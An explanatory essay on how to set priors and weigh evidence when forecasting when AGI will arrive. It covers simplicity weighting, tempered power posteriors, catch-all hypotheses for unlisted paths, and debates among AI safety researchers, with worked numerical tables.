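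They also point out that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, and suggest counting all existing scientific knowledge as data. This is a good reply when the laws imply different pasts. For example, a law that implied no growth in computing power since 1956 would fail in any reasonable language. But it doesn't help us choose between an exponential trend and one that stalls after 2030, because their predictions are identical until 2030. At the end of 2026, only the prior and indirect evidence, such as facts about budgets and power stations, can separate them.

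Specifying one of sixteen thresholds takes four more bits, which brings the total for "AGI arrives at the eighth doubling" to 15 bits and gives it 1/16 of the exponential trend's weight. The sixteen versions together still have the trend's original weight, so the penalty affects only a forecaster who insists on one threshold without evidence.

How the threshold is coded can still change the forecast greatly. One common code for whole numbers uses one bit for 1, three bits for 2 and 3, and five bits for 4 to 7. If the forecaster codes the number of doublings still needed this way, half the trend's probability falls on the next doubling, which would come in 2027. If the forecaster instead counts doublings from the level of ten years ago and discards the ten thresholds already passed, that share falls to 8%. An even spread avoids this problem but needs an upper limit, and raising that limit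 from 16 doublings to 32 moves the trend's median from 2034 to 2042.

Critics can also object that several simple trends disagree. Weighting the trends by description length keeps that disagreement as spread in the forecast, with each trend contributing its own dates. The weighting also gives a reason to distrust a trend found by searching. If a forecaster tried a thousand measures of progress and kept the one that pointed to 2029, specifying which of the thousand it was takes about ten bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about a thousand.

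### Simplicity and maximum entropy

Maximum entropy and simplicity seem to conflict. With no constraints and every string counted equally, maximum entropy gives the uniform prior, under which past observations don't change predictions. A simplicity prior doesn't favor spread as such, and it can give a high weight to a law that puts AGI in a single year if that law is short.

An even spread agrees with Solomonoff's formula if it is over programs. Suppose a machine needs only the first ten bits of a 20-bit program to print some sequence and ignores the rest. The remaining ten bits can take any of 1,024 values, so 1,024 of the 20-bit programs print that sequence. Only 32 print a sequence that needs a particular 15-bit beginning. Choosing a 20-bit program at random therefore favours the first sequence by 32 to 1, the same ratio as under Solomonoff's formula.

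Rathmanner and Hutter call this a fundamental justification for Ockham's razor, but the result still depends on the choice to spread probability over programs and the choice of machine that runs them. Those choices play the same role as the base measure in maximum entropy.

Jaynes's method also leads to this formula. If we fix the average description length of the hypotheses and maximise entropy over them, the weights take the form 2^(−λL), where L is the length and λ depends on the average we chose. Solomonoff's weights are the case where λ is 1. But nobody is likely to know the average length in advance, any more than the mean wait, so this shows that the two methods are related more than it justifies the prior.

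A forecaster can use simplicity to weight the laws and maximum entropy to fill in the quantities that a law leaves open, as with the even spread over sixteen thresholds in the example. The simplicity weights are less sensitive to how the wait is expressed, because rewriting a law in terms of the logarithm of the wait adds only the few bits needed to convert one to the other.

### What belongs in the prior and what counts as evidence

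In 2025 the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated these matters in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski began with a chance of about 50% that superintelligence, a system better than humans at almost everything, would arrive by around 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading labs' existing line of work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030. He also uses an unusual threshold for AGI. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines it as something that can have very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out.

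All three laws in the worked example appear in the exchange between Demski and Benson-Tilsen. Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam of unknown height. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, the stock of human writing, which was now fully open. He also imagined someone who saw carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicted a horse-drawn carriage that could haul a skyscraper. People did build more powerful vehicles, but only by inventing other things. Demski agreed that most exponentials eventually flatten, but said that new ones had kept taking over from the old.

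Demski also expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply after 2030, because investment in computing could not keep growing tenfold at a time. This drop puzzled Benson-Tilsen, who thought the forecast should spread probability over many possible amounts of remaining progress. He asked why it wasn't more like a constant 10% chance every year.

Demski has the better argument here. The worked example spreads the threshold evenly over sixteen doublings, and the yearly chance of AGI still falls by about half, from 4.2% in 2030 to about 2%, if growth slows after 2030. The slowdown causes this fall, so it doesn't require a special threshold near 2030. This doesn't show that the chance before 2030 should be as high as 50%, and Demski had lowered it to about 30% by the end of the exchange.

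Benson-Tilsen set out his own case in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge, so before looking at the evidence AGI is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. Forecasters should therefore take a fairly uninformed view, which means a smeared-out and so "long" timeline.

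Demski objected to the second step because a similar argument would show that bridges are always a long way off. Steel is very unlikely to form a bridge by chance, but engineers build bridges deliberately. Similarly, a working mind may need a very long description, which makes it unlikely to appear by accident, but the law governing when people build one can still be short. Benson-Tilsen answered that engineers first need to understand loads and materials, and that AI researchers lack the equivalent knowledge. The claim about what AI researchers lack needs its own evidence.

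The last step repeats Humbali's mistake if nothing else supports it, because a spread-out forecast need not be late. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives equal odds to every number of missing ideas from one to ten, and expects researchers to find one every five years. The forecast then spans fifty years, with a median of 25 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2030. That chance is well below Demski's figure and more than double Benson-Tilsen's. Getting below 4% at this pace requires near-certainty that more than one idea is missing, which an uninformed forecaster would not have.

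When Demski said he couldn't see where this large obstacle came from, Benson-Tilsen replied, "Fundamentally it's priors." Demski later commented that he doubted there was a single correct starting point. Someone who starts out knowing that steel doesn't form bridges on its own should also be surprised to find a planet with intelligent life, an industrial revolution and computers, so they have a lot of updating to do before saying anything about AGI. Demski worried that moving facts between the prior and the evidence made it easy to leave some out.

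In principle, forecasters can draw the line between prior and evidence anywhere, as long as they count each fact exactly once. Rathmanner and Hutter describe someone who draws ten black balls from an urn. That person can treat the draws as evidence or start afresh with a prior that already favours black, and the next prediction is the same. For AGI, someone who includes the labs' intense efforts in the prior can't count them again as evidence, and someone who leaves them out of the prior has to add them later.

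The more substantial disagreement is over likelihoods. Demski thought that being able to talk to a computer much as one would to a human was strong evidence that AGI was near. Benson-Tilsen replied that forecasters should also have updated toward thinking that fluent conversation requires less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. If so, fluent conversation with computers was fairly probable even in a world where AGI was decades away, and is weaker evidence about the date.

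Forecasters can make such disputes easier to settle by stating in advance which results would surprise them. Benson-Tilsen listed things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years, including inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting and doing insightful science unaided. A reader later asked whether AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind. He answered "very little", because proving a new result is different from inventing a concept that others go on to use. His answer is consistent with the list, but Demski had already worried that people could keep redefining "creative" to mean whatever AI can't yet do. Choosing a likelihood after seeing the result doesn't address that worry.

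## Mistakes in evidence, likelihoods and priors

Forecasters who suspect an error can check for three kinds of mistake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, listed them in a reply to Yudkowsky's exercise, posting as So8res. Forecasters may have misread the evidence and updated on something that never happened. They may have used the wrong likelihoods or priors, or multiplied them wrongly. Or they may have failed to think of the right hypothesis. Soares considers this last mistake by far the most common, and it needs its own remedies.

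Soares argues that correcting misread evidence or a bad likelihood moves a forecast back towards the prior, whereas Humbali assumed it would move the forecast towards maximum entropy. These can be opposite directions, because a prior that favours simple hypotheses may be narrow.

### Undoing an update

Soares gives the example of people who think they have seen an object defy gravity. They may no longer know what a dropped phone will do, so their predictions spread out. If they learn that they were mistaken about what they saw, they become almost certain again that phones fall.

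The same thing can happen with AI. The forecaster in the opening example gave fast progress a 30% prior, and a new system's success on a hard test raised that to 56%. Suppose the developer then finds that the test answers were in the training data. The system would have passed whether progress was fast or slow, so the forecaster has to undo the update. The forecast moves later, as the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 49% back to 31%. It also narrows, as the entropy over the two hypotheses falls from 0.99 bits to 0.88.

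If the forecaster had instead believed a false report that the system failed, discarding that report would raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from 22% to 31% and the entropy from 0.67 to 0.88 bits, making the forecast earlier and wider. A forecaster who then learns the true result has to update again. For example, if a reported pass was really a failure, the chance falls from 49% to 31% when the forecaster discards the report, then to 22% when they account for the failure.

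Undoing an update usually widens a forecast, as Soares concedes. In this example, the test reduces entropy by 0.11 bits on average over its two possible results. But a particular result can increase entropy, especially if the prior made that result improbable. *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes the same effect in ordinary statistics. When the data support a value far in the tail of the prior, the posterior is a compromise between the prior and the data, and it can be wider than the prior.

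Forecasters have also disagreed about how to read an old forecast. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky criticizes the roboticist Hans Moravec for predicting AGI around 2010 by comparing computers with brains. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was probably a misreading. Moravec had written in 1988 that, if past trends continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would have its major effects sometime between those dates, with wide error bars.

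If Christiano is right, anyone who gave less weight to hardware-based forecasts because this one had failed should restore some of that weight. Doing so could move their forecast earlier or later, since Moravec's method pointed to 2030 or earlier and Cotra's to about 2050.

### Giving the evidence less weight

Forecasters may have read the evidence correctly but doubt their likelihoods. One remedy is *tempering*, which raises every likelihood to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

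P(h|e) ∝ P(h) × P(e|h)^a

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the forecaster still has to rescale the results to sum to one. Statisticians call the result a *power posterior* and often refer to *a* as the *learning rate*. Setting *a* to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 makes every likelihood 1, so only the prior remains.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in an early period, 30% in a middle period and 20% in a late period. A discouraging piece of evidence has likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under these three hypotheses. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12, which normalize to posteriors of 19%, 35% and 46%. The table shows what happens if the forecaster then distrusts different parts of the calculation. To flatten the prior, the forecaster gives each period a probability of one third.

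| Treatment | Early | Middle | Late | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 19% | 35% | 46% | 1.50 bits |
| Evidence tempered, *a* = 0.5 | 33% | 34% | 33% | 1.58 bits |
| Evidence ignored, *a* = 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| Prior flattened | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.30 bits |
| Prior flattened and evidence tempered | 19% | 33% | 47% | 1.50 bits |

The posterior was a compromise between a prior that favoured early arrival and evidence that favoured late arrival, so doubting the evidence makes the forecast earlier and doubting the prior makes it later. Doubting both, as in the last row, leaves the forecast almost unchanged. A forecaster who says only "I might be wrong" has given no reason to choose one row over another.

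More doubt doesn't always mean higher entropy either. As *a* falls from 1 to 0, the forecast first widens and then narrows. Flattening the prior raises the prior's entropy but lowers the final forecast's entropy by 0.2 bits, because the prior no longer conflicts with the evidence.

### Evidence that may be worthless

Tempering treats all the evidence as somewhat weaker than it looks. A forecaster may instead think that the evidence is either sound or worthless, and be unsure which. If *w* is the probability that it is worthless, the likelihood becomes

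P(e|h) = (1 − w) × L(h) + w × c

where L(h) is the original likelihood and *c* is the probability of seeing this evidence from a worthless source, which is the same for every hypothesis.

In the example, the forecaster gave the evidence a 26% chance of appearing (0.05 + 0.09 + 0.12). If *c* is also 26% and *w* is 50%, the forecast is the average of the prior and the ordinary posterior, at 35%, 32% and 33%. That is close to the tempered result, but the forecast depends on *c*, the chance that a worthless source would have produced this evidence. It becomes 44%, 31% and 25% if *c* is 100%, and 24%, 34% and 42% if *c* is 5%. An essay arguing that AGI is far away is closer to the 100% case, since somebody would have written one whatever the true date.

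The two methods differ most when the evidence looks overwhelming. If it favours one hypothesis over another by a million to one, tempering with *a* at 0.5 reduces the ratio to a thousand to one. Allowing a 10% chance that the evidence is worthless, and assuming that a worthless source would produce it half the time, reduces the original ratio to 19 to 1. This allowance for worthless evidence is the better model for a dramatic result that may be a fraud or a bug. Tempering suits evidence that the forecaster has counted more than once. For example, if ten benchmark results are five results published twice, setting *a* to 0.5 corrects the error exactly.

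In the dialogue, Yudkowsky wants to discard the biological forecasts. He compares them to a calculation in which destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, the smartest people have about 190, and technology will close the gap in fifteen years. The 200 is invented, so trying other guesses would not fix the calculation. In the terms used here, Yudkowsky sets *a* to 0. Cotra's report also used observed trends in the price of computing, and a reader who thinks those trends are evidence about AGI would choose a higher value.

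### How Bayes' rule fails when every hypothesis is false

Statisticians often use tempering when they suspect that every hypothesis on their list is false, because Bayes' rule can then make people very confident in one false hypothesis over another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin. An observer believes that it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and gives the two hypotheses equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses produce 55 heads, the ten extra heads put the odds at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin gives at least 55 of one side in about 37% of such runs, so two observers who see different runs can easily become almost certain of opposite false hypotheses.

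A forecaster who considers only "AGI within five years" and "no AGI this century" could swing between them in the same way if AGI is actually thirty years away. The coin's observer can fix this by considering every chance of heads between 20% and 80%, but adding hypotheses doesn't always help.

Grünwald and van Ommen show this by fitting curves to simulated data. About half the points were random noise around a flat line at zero, and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The candidate curves included the flat line and polynomials of up to the fiftieth degree. The models' only false assumption was that the noise was equally strong everywhere. With 100 points, standard Bayesian inference produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. It predicted well when given only the noisy points, so the harm came from the points exactly on the correct line. Averaging many complicated curves gave very confident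 predictions at the origin, and their success there outweighed their errors elsewhere. Tempering with a power of about 0.4 brought the curve back close to the flat line.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, explain where such a power might come from. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that fit the model. Instead of requiring the ideal data to equal the observations, their method requires only that the two be close. If the typical size of the corruption is uncertain in a particular way, the resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a tempered one, with

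a = 1/(1 + n/α)

Here *n* is the number of observations, and α is larger when less corruption is expected. Tempering *n* observations with this power is like having only *n* × *a* of them, which never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair, with even prior odds, when recording errors might shift the share of heads by about two percentage points. That tolerance sets α at 1,250. If 100,000 tosses give 51% heads, the standard posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million. The coarsened posterior probability is 96%, because the method treats the data as about 1,235 tosses. With 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%, so the method still detects large discrepancies. Its main drawback, they say, is that the posterior stays too wide if the data are cleaner than expected.

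*Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* has since applied the idea by tempering a model for finding recurring patterns of mutation, because the untempered model does well on data simulated from it but worse on data that does not exactly fit its assumptions.

### Choosing the power

To set the power on the likelihood, Miller and Dunson need an estimate of how large the corruption is, which a forecaster may not have. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* justifies updating with a measure of prediction error, called a loss, when there is no trustworthy probability model. But doubling every loss doubles the data's influence without changing which hypothesis is best, so the scale of the loss has to be chosen separately, just as the power does.

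SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's method for choosing the power, tries several powers, uses each to predict every observation from the earlier ones, and keeps the one with the lowest total error. Each prediction's error is the average error of individual hypotheses drawn from the tempered posterior, so a power can't score well just because a blend of bad hypotheses predicts well. When they chose the power *a* by ordinary Bayesian methods instead, it stayed close to 1 and the bad predictions continued.

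*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares SafeBayes with three alternatives. Two match the information in the tempered posterior to a benchmark. The third adjusts *a* until, for example, 95% intervals contain the best-fitting value about 95% of the time in resampled data, and it generally produced the best-calibrated intervals. In some examples, the model was too wrong for any of the methods to repair.

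Predictive accuracy often can't settle which power to raise the likelihood to when tempering it. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 datasets and tried powers from 0.01 to 100. With a moderately large sample, almost all of the powers gave equally good predictions, because the data had already narrowed the parameters so much. The power did matter in small samples, but cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from the fit, mostly led to ignoring either the data or the prior. They also point out that tempering does not by itself make a wrong model's predictions well calibrated, since even the best version of that model is still wrong.

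Another proposal is to choose the power that makes the observed data look typical of the model's predictions. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a standard linear model with normally distributed errors, this check can't distinguish one power from another. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that methods for choosing the power are designed for different goals, so there isn't a single correct power.

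### What carries over to a single arrival date

These methods tune the power on repeated observations, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to use. Forecasters could tune it on related events, such as benchmark scores or the measured speed of AI research. But a power that works well for predicting next year's scores may be wrong for the step from scores to AGI, where the hypotheses are probably much worse. Forecasters have little data for that step, so they have to choose *a* by judgement.

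Miller and Dunson's idea of a smaller effective sample is still useful. Suppose 100 benchmarks each favour fast progress over slow by 1.2 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the benchmarks were independent gives odds of about 80 million to one, which nobody should believe. If the forecaster thinks shared flaws make the benchmarks worth no more than ten independent measurements, α is 10 and *a* is 1/11. The odds become about 5 to 1, and more benchmarks of the same kind could never raise them above about 6 to 1. The figure of ten is a guess, but readers can dispute it by asking how much the benchmarks have in common, which gives them more to examine than a general request for humility would.

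Modellers who run simulations can coarsen an observation directly by keeping every simulated history that comes reasonably close to it. The AI Futures Project kept only the histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. That figure was a rough estimate, so a wide tolerance around it would be easier to defend than a narrow one. A wide tolerance would also bring back some slower and some faster histories, so its effect on the median depends on how many of each the model produced.

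### Errors with a known direction

Naam complains that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. This is more specific than general doubt because it identifies the direction of the error. Soares argues that forecasters who can predict the direction of an error should remove it. If they tend to overestimate a certain kind of likelihood, they should lower those estimates until they no longer expect them to be too high.

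In the example with three periods, suppose the forecaster discovers that they habitually double the likelihood of bad news under late arrival. Correcting that likelihood from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the posterior to 25%, 45% and 30%. Tempering with *a* at 0.5 would have given 33%, 34% and 33%. That also moves the forecast earlier, but it leaves the middle period about eleven percentage points too low, even though its likelihood needed no correction.

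Doubt about a likelihood may not change the posterior if we don't know whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the likelihood under late arrival is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Bayes' rule uses the average, which is still 0.6, so the posterior stays at 19%, 35% and 46%. Soares is right that such doubt isn't a reason to add entropy.

However, errors that look balanced may not be. The forecaster might think the likelihood under early arrival, 0.1, could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The possible values are 0.033 and 0.3, which average 0.167, and using that average raises the probability of early arrival from 19% to 28%. The true value can be far above a very small estimate but only slightly below it, so a forecaster who is unsure of a small likelihood's order of magnitude should usually raise it. This fits Soares's rule because it corrects an error with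 a predictable direction, but someone who thinks only in terms of "too high or too low" could easily miss the error.

Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that it is very easy to worry about being wrong, but much harder to see in which direction a forecast is probably wrong. Forecasters who can't see this can still check whether their past errors leaned in one direction, as Lifland did with the AI Futures Project's model.

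### Flattening the prior

Soares also objects to flattening the prior over all hypotheses to express self-doubt, because he argues that forecasters who do this can no longer learn. This objection is too strong for a short list of hypotheses, since flattening the prior over the three periods in the table gave the evidence more influence. It does apply to a prior over complete histories, where equal weights make the future independent of the past, as they did for strings of ones and zeros.

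Adding a little of the flat prior is harmless even there. Suppose someone gives even odds to a machine that always prints ones and another that prints ones and zeros at random. After twenty ones, the odds favour the first machine by about a million to one, and the flat part of the prior has almost no influence. Reducing the penalty on complexity is riskier. If each extra bit of description divided a hypothesis's weight by 1.4 instead of 2, the long descriptions would together outweigh the short ones, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with each bit.

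For arrival dates, the main problem with a flat prior is again the choice of base measure. If the forecaster splits the late period in half and gives all four periods equal priors, the same evidence produces a forecast of 6%, 19% and 75% for the original three periods. The probability of late arrival rises by 15 percentage points only because the forecaster divided the dates differently.

Spreading probability out can also create false confidence. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses predicting whether two satellites will collide. If the tracking data are poor, the satellites' estimated positions spread over such a large region that the calculated chance of a collision becomes tiny, even when the satellites are on course to hit each other. Yudkowsky's forecaster with the 50,000-year median was overconfident about the next millennium in the same way.

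Grünwald and van Ommen found that a prior can be too wide even when the model is correct. In one of their experiments, the prior variance of a curve's coefficients was about 1,000 times too large. Tempering improved the predictions considerably because it kept the estimates closer to the centre of the prior. Flattening the prior further would have made the problem worse.

### When some flattening is justified

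The best argument for flattening comes from forecasters' records. Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds on many questions, studies the evidence, and announces 90% confidence in each answer, but is right only 75% of the time. The stated odds are 9 to 1, but the real odds are 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, the record supports setting the exponent *a* to 0.5. If the forecaster exaggerates stronger claims to the same degree, a stated 99% should become about 91%.

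This correction follows Soares's advice, because overconfidence is an error with a known direction. It can also correct underconfidence. Someone whose 75% claims came true 90% of the time should set *a* to 2, which would usually narrow the forecast. A record on elections or software releases may be a poor guide to accuracy about AGI, though, so the forecaster still has to judge how similar the questions are.

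Even without a record, a forecaster who has multiplied dozens of likelihoods has good reason to temper the result, because the pieces of evidence are rarely independent and it is easy to count the same fact twice. Tempering too much can also do harm. In an analysis of ancient Greek texts, *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) found that a power of 0.6 gave the best results, while at 0.3 the model collapsed and its overall predictions got worse.

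## Hypotheses the forecaster has not thought of

Soares's third kind of mistake is to leave the right hypothesis off the list. Undoing an update or tempering the evidence can't fix this, because both only move probability among the listed hypotheses.

### Why Bayes' rule can't find a missing hypothesis

Bayes' rule makes the posteriors of the listed hypotheses add up to one, so if the evidence fits all of them badly, the least bad one still becomes more probable. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. The inspector thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five test positive. That result had a probability of one in ten billion in a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 in a careless one. An inspector who started with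 even odds is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

Then the inspector thinks of contaminated test strips, which would turn every test positive. The result would then be certain, which is 3,125 times as probable as it was in a careless kitchen. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, contaminated strips would have ended up with a probability of 86%. But the inspector hadn't listed them, which in effect gave them a prior of zero that no evidence could raise.

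The only warning was that the result was improbable under both listed hypotheses. Such warnings are hard to interpret because detailed evidence is nearly always improbable. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but that low probability alone is no reason to think the coin is biased. A low probability is suspicious only if some other hypothesis would have made the result much more probable, and the forecaster may not have thought of that hypothesis.

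The AI Futures Project's filtering of simulated histories had the same limit. It picked out the best histories the model could produce, but it couldn't show what the model had left out.

### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the others is true. A doctor does this by allowing for "some unknown disease". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a newly discovered disease gets its own place on the list, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

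Several statisticians debated this repair in a 1962 discussion, reprinted as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Leonard Savage held that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", but admitted that the probability of an observation under that hypothesis would be vague. G. A. Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley was content to give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε and to make every other probability conditional on their being false. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1. He also remarked that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", since mathematicians usually use ε for tiny quantities.

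The vagueness of the catch-all can dominate a forecast. Suppose a forecaster reserves 30% for the catch-all, then sees a result that had a 4% chance under the listed hypotheses together. The catch-all's probability rises to 68% if the result had a 20% chance under it, but falls to 10% if the result had a 1% chance. The forecaster has no model for choosing between 20% and 1%.

Salmon argues in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all hypothesis is impossible to estimate. The catch-all covers every theory that nobody has thought of, including some that would make the evidence certain, so estimating its likelihood means guessing the future history of science. Salmon suggests comparing two listed theories at a time, since the catch-all cancels out of the ratio of their posteriors. That ratio is enough for a physicist choosing between theories,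 but a forecast of dates needs the probability of each hypothesis. Someone who knows only that fast progress is three times as probable as slow progress can't give the chance of AGI by 2030 if both hypotheses may be false.

Barnard also warned against comparing probabilities that rest on different lists of hypotheses. Two forecasters may both give a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, but if one considered three paths to AGI and the other considered thirty, the matching figures don't show that they agree.

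### How much probability to reserve

The philosopher Abner Shimony thought that experience could guide the size of the reserve. According to Salmon, he argued that science has proved difficult and frustrating, so explicit hypotheses should start with fairly low probabilities and the catch-all with a fairly high one. Salmon gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who argued over whether light was a wave or a stream of particles. Neither theory could explain why some gases block light of one exact wavelength but not light of nearby wavelengths. The explanation came with the overthrow of classical physics, a possibility neither side had considered.

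The reserve can also be too large. In *Vindication*, Shimony asks that any seriously proposed hypothesis start with enough probability to have a chance of winning. He adds that if an unspecified suspicion of bias could discredit every test, scepticism would block all inquiry. Humbali's "What if you're wrong?" is this kind of unspecified suspicion.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford infers from the history of science that today's best theories probably have rivals nobody has conceived, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. As mechanics progressed from Aristotle's to Descartes's, Newton's and today's, the evidence available when each theory was accepted also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concedes that history is fallible evidence. Philip Kitcher replies that scientists should wait until someone produces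 a rival and then judge whether it is a serious threat.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that Stanford's cases are all theories that scientists later abandoned. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, an abandoned theory will nearly always have lost to a new one. Stanford's cases are therefore weak evidence of how many current theories have unconceived rivals. Ruhmkorff's comparison is that people who are bad at spotting tigers can't conclude that tigers are probably always nearby.

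This objection is stronger for a well-tested theory of light than for a forecast of AGI. By most thresholds nobody has built AGI, so no account of how to build it has been confirmed by doing so. The historical record is a good reason to reserve some probability for hypotheses the forecaster has not thought of, but it doesn't determine how much.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their own method *open-minded Bayesianism*. It gives the catch-all a prior of τ, with no fixed value, and scales down the prior of each listed hypothesis to make room:

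P(h) = (1 − τ) × P(h | the list is complete)

If τ were 30%, the opening example's priors of 30% for fast progress and 70% for slow would become 21% and 49%. A forecaster who then thought of a third hypothesis and gave it 10% would take that 10% from the catch-all and leave the other two priors unchanged. The forecaster would next apply the old evidence to the new hypothesis, as the inspector did with the test strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that, between such discoveries, the forecaster leave the catch-all unmentioned and treat every probability as conditional on the current list of hypotheses.

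The philosopher John Earman worried that a catch-all hypothesis would run out of probability. If each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, a catch-all that starts at 30% falls below 1% after five of them, leaving little for later ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never assigning a number to τ, the catch-all's probability, and concede that the problem returns for anyone who does. A forecaster who wants a single distribution over dates has to choose a number. But a forecaster who has had to add five hypotheses has also learned that the original list was poor, which is a reason to raise the catch-all's probability again.

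*Ad hoc* hypotheses cause more trouble. The inspector could have supposed that those five dishes, and no others, were bound to be infected, which also makes the result certain. Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that the forecaster's probabilities eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and proposes a forward-looking version that keeps a form of it. A forecaster who invents an explanation after a surprise should be wary of counting the surprise as strong evidence for it, and should look mainly at what the explanation predicts next.

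### Reserving 30% for unlisted paths

Suppose a forecaster's listed hypotheses put the median at the end of 2035, and the forecaster reserves 30% for the catch-all. The effect depends on when the forecaster would expect AGI if every listed hypothesis were false. It might come sooner, because someone finds a cheap way to build it, or later, because all the listed paths meet an obstacle. The forecaster might also expect it to come either sooner or later without knowing which. The figures below are invented and spread the probability evenly within each period.

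| Distribution | 2027–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2040 | 2041–2050 | 2051–2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hypotheses | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Unlisted, faster | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Unlisted, slower | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Unlisted, either | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Giving the listed hypotheses 70% and each version of the catch-all 30% produces these forecasts:

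| Assumption about unlisted paths | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | After 2050 or never | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-all | 20% | 50% | 20% | End of 2035 | 2028 to 2084 |
| Faster | 29% | 56% | 17% | Late 2034 | 2028 to 2080 |
| Slower | 17% | 41% | 29% | Mid-2038 | 2029 to 2099 |
| Either | 26% | 50% | 26% | End of 2035 | 2028 to 2099 |

Only the last assumption widens the forecast at both ends without moving the median, which is the effect people usually expect from humility. Under the first, the forecaster accepts a 30% chance that none of their hypotheses is true, yet their interval becomes slightly narrower.

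Publishing the top row unchanged has the same effect as assuming that unlisted paths would take as long as listed ones. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume anything about the unlisted paths can still calculate the earliest and latest possible medians. The median would be in 2032 if every unlisted path led to AGI almost at once, and in 2042 if none ever did.

### Cheaper methods and unforeseen obstacles

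Soares thinks forecasters can narrow down the hypotheses they have not thought of, because methods that nobody has invented may still have predictable properties. Yudkowsky, for example, relies on the prediction that AGI will require less hardware as knowledge grows. An estimate based on methods known today leaves out these future reductions, so its date will be too late.

He expects those savings to be large because the brain is inefficient. Most neurons fire well under 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do far more efficiently in sequence. He also estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires.

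Yudkowsky has a second argument. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when a computer can be supplied with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks that anyone who learned how the first AGI used computation would find comparing its computation with a brain's just as useless, and that forecasters should therefore discount the comparison now. This is a good reason to drop the comparison, but not to forecast an earlier or later date. Yudkowsky himself tells the character based on Moravec that the first AGI might need more or less hardware than a brain.

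The case that unconsidered methods would make AGI arrive earlier has to rest on falling compute requirements, and it assumes that a known method would work. If a known method would certainly produce AGI with a given amount of compute, finding one that needs less can only bring the date forward. If no known method would work with any amount of compute, the estimate isn't an upper limit, and the true requirement could fall every year and still be above it. Cotra's forecast also allowed for better algorithms, so only reductions in compute beyond that allowance would make its predicted date too late.

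Surprises can also raise the estimate of how much computing AGI needs. Yudkowsky accepts that slow chemical changes inside neurons might turn out to do far more of the brain's computing than people thought, and says surprises of this kind do happen. The character based on Moravec reckons that an error of a factor of a thousand equals ten years of progress in computing, so an error of that size would move the forecast ten years earlier or later, depending on its direction.

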